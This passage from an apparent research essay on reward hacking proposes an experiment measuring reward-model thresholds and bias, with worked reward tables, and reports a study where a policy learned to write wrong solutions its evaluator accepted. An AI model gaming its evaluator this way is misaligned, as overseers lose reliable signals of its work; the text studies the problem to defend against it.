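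The run may have been too short for hacking to appear. The medical run of Yang and colleagues did not peak until about step 240. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy rewarded according to an evaluator model's answers to questions about the policy's solutions, such as whether they were correct. The policy's accuracy rose and then levelled off. When training continued far past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1 percent of prompts prevented the collapse.

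### An experiment to separate the views

None of these studies measures a preference model's threshold and bias as a policy trains on it and then changes only the verdicts on close pairs. The experiment proposed below would do both.

It needs a gold reward that is exact and has many levels, like the word count in Word Collector. Prompts with 20 checkable requirements would work, with quality defined as the number that a response meets. Researchers would train a reward model on pairs labelled by this count, and then train a policy on its scores until the gold reward falls, saving checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint, they would fit a psychometric function to pairs of the policy's own responses:

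P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−(g + b f)/s)).

Here g is the quality gap, f is the difference in a suspected source of bias, such as length, and b is how many quality points the reward model gives for each unit of f. As before, s determines the just-noticeable difference, and λ is the share of pairs on which the verdict does not depend on g or f.

Researchers would also fit the curve to equally good responses from the starting policy, which they could find by sampling many responses and keeping those with the highest gold reward. If the threshold is higher for the trained policy's responses than for these, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. If it is high for both, the reward model judges good responses poorly in general.

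Next, they would return to a checkpoint from shortly before the gold reward peaked and continue training in four runs. Each response's reward would be the share of comparisons it wins within its group, as in Wang and colleagues' method, with a tie counting as half a win. The first run would keep the reward model's verdicts. The second would treat close pairs, those with a quality gap below the threshold at that checkpoint, as ties. The third would use gold verdicts for close pairs only, and the fourth would use them only for the clearer pairs.

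Suppose four responses have qualities of 16, 12, 11 and 10, and the threshold is 3. The reward model ranks the response with quality 10 first because it is long, and orders the other three correctly. The four responses would receive the following rewards.

| Quality | Original verdicts | Close pairs tied | Gold verdicts on close pairs | Gold verdicts on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
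| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Ties reduce the long response's reward, but it still scores as well as the best response. Correcting the clear pairs is the only change that puts the best response ahead of all the others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) still gives a practical reason to try ties. When an output is almost identical to its target, forcing a judge to choose between them gives an unreliable signal.

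The four views predict different results.

| View | Fitted curve late in training | Close pairs tied | Gold verdicts on close pairs | Gold verdicts on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models cannot rank the best responses | Threshold rises, or most quality gaps fall below it | Quality levels off | Quality keeps rising | Quality still falls |
| Reward models see differences that do not matter | Equally good responses still get different scores | Quality stops falling | Little better than ties | Quality still falls |
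| Systematic error drives reward hacking | Bias or λ grows, whatever the threshold does | Quality still falls | Quality still falls | Quality stops falling |
| Clear differences matter more than fine ones | Threshold has little bearing on the outcome | Little change | Little change | Quality improves faster |

If nearly all pairs have become close, the run with gold verdicts on close pairs is in effect training the policy on the gold reward, and almost any view would predict success. Treating close pairs as ties is a fairer test because it adds no information about which response is better. As with reward clustering, researchers should compare the runs at equal KL distances.

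A small bias would mostly affect close pairs, so treating those pairs as ties could stop the decline even if bias had caused it. A fifth run could check for this by deciding each close pair with a coin toss. The tosses would give the policy no more information about quality than ties do, but their errors, unlike those in the original verdicts, would follow no pattern. If quality levels off with coin tosses but falls with the original verdicts, the pattern in the errors caused the decline, not coarse resolution alone.
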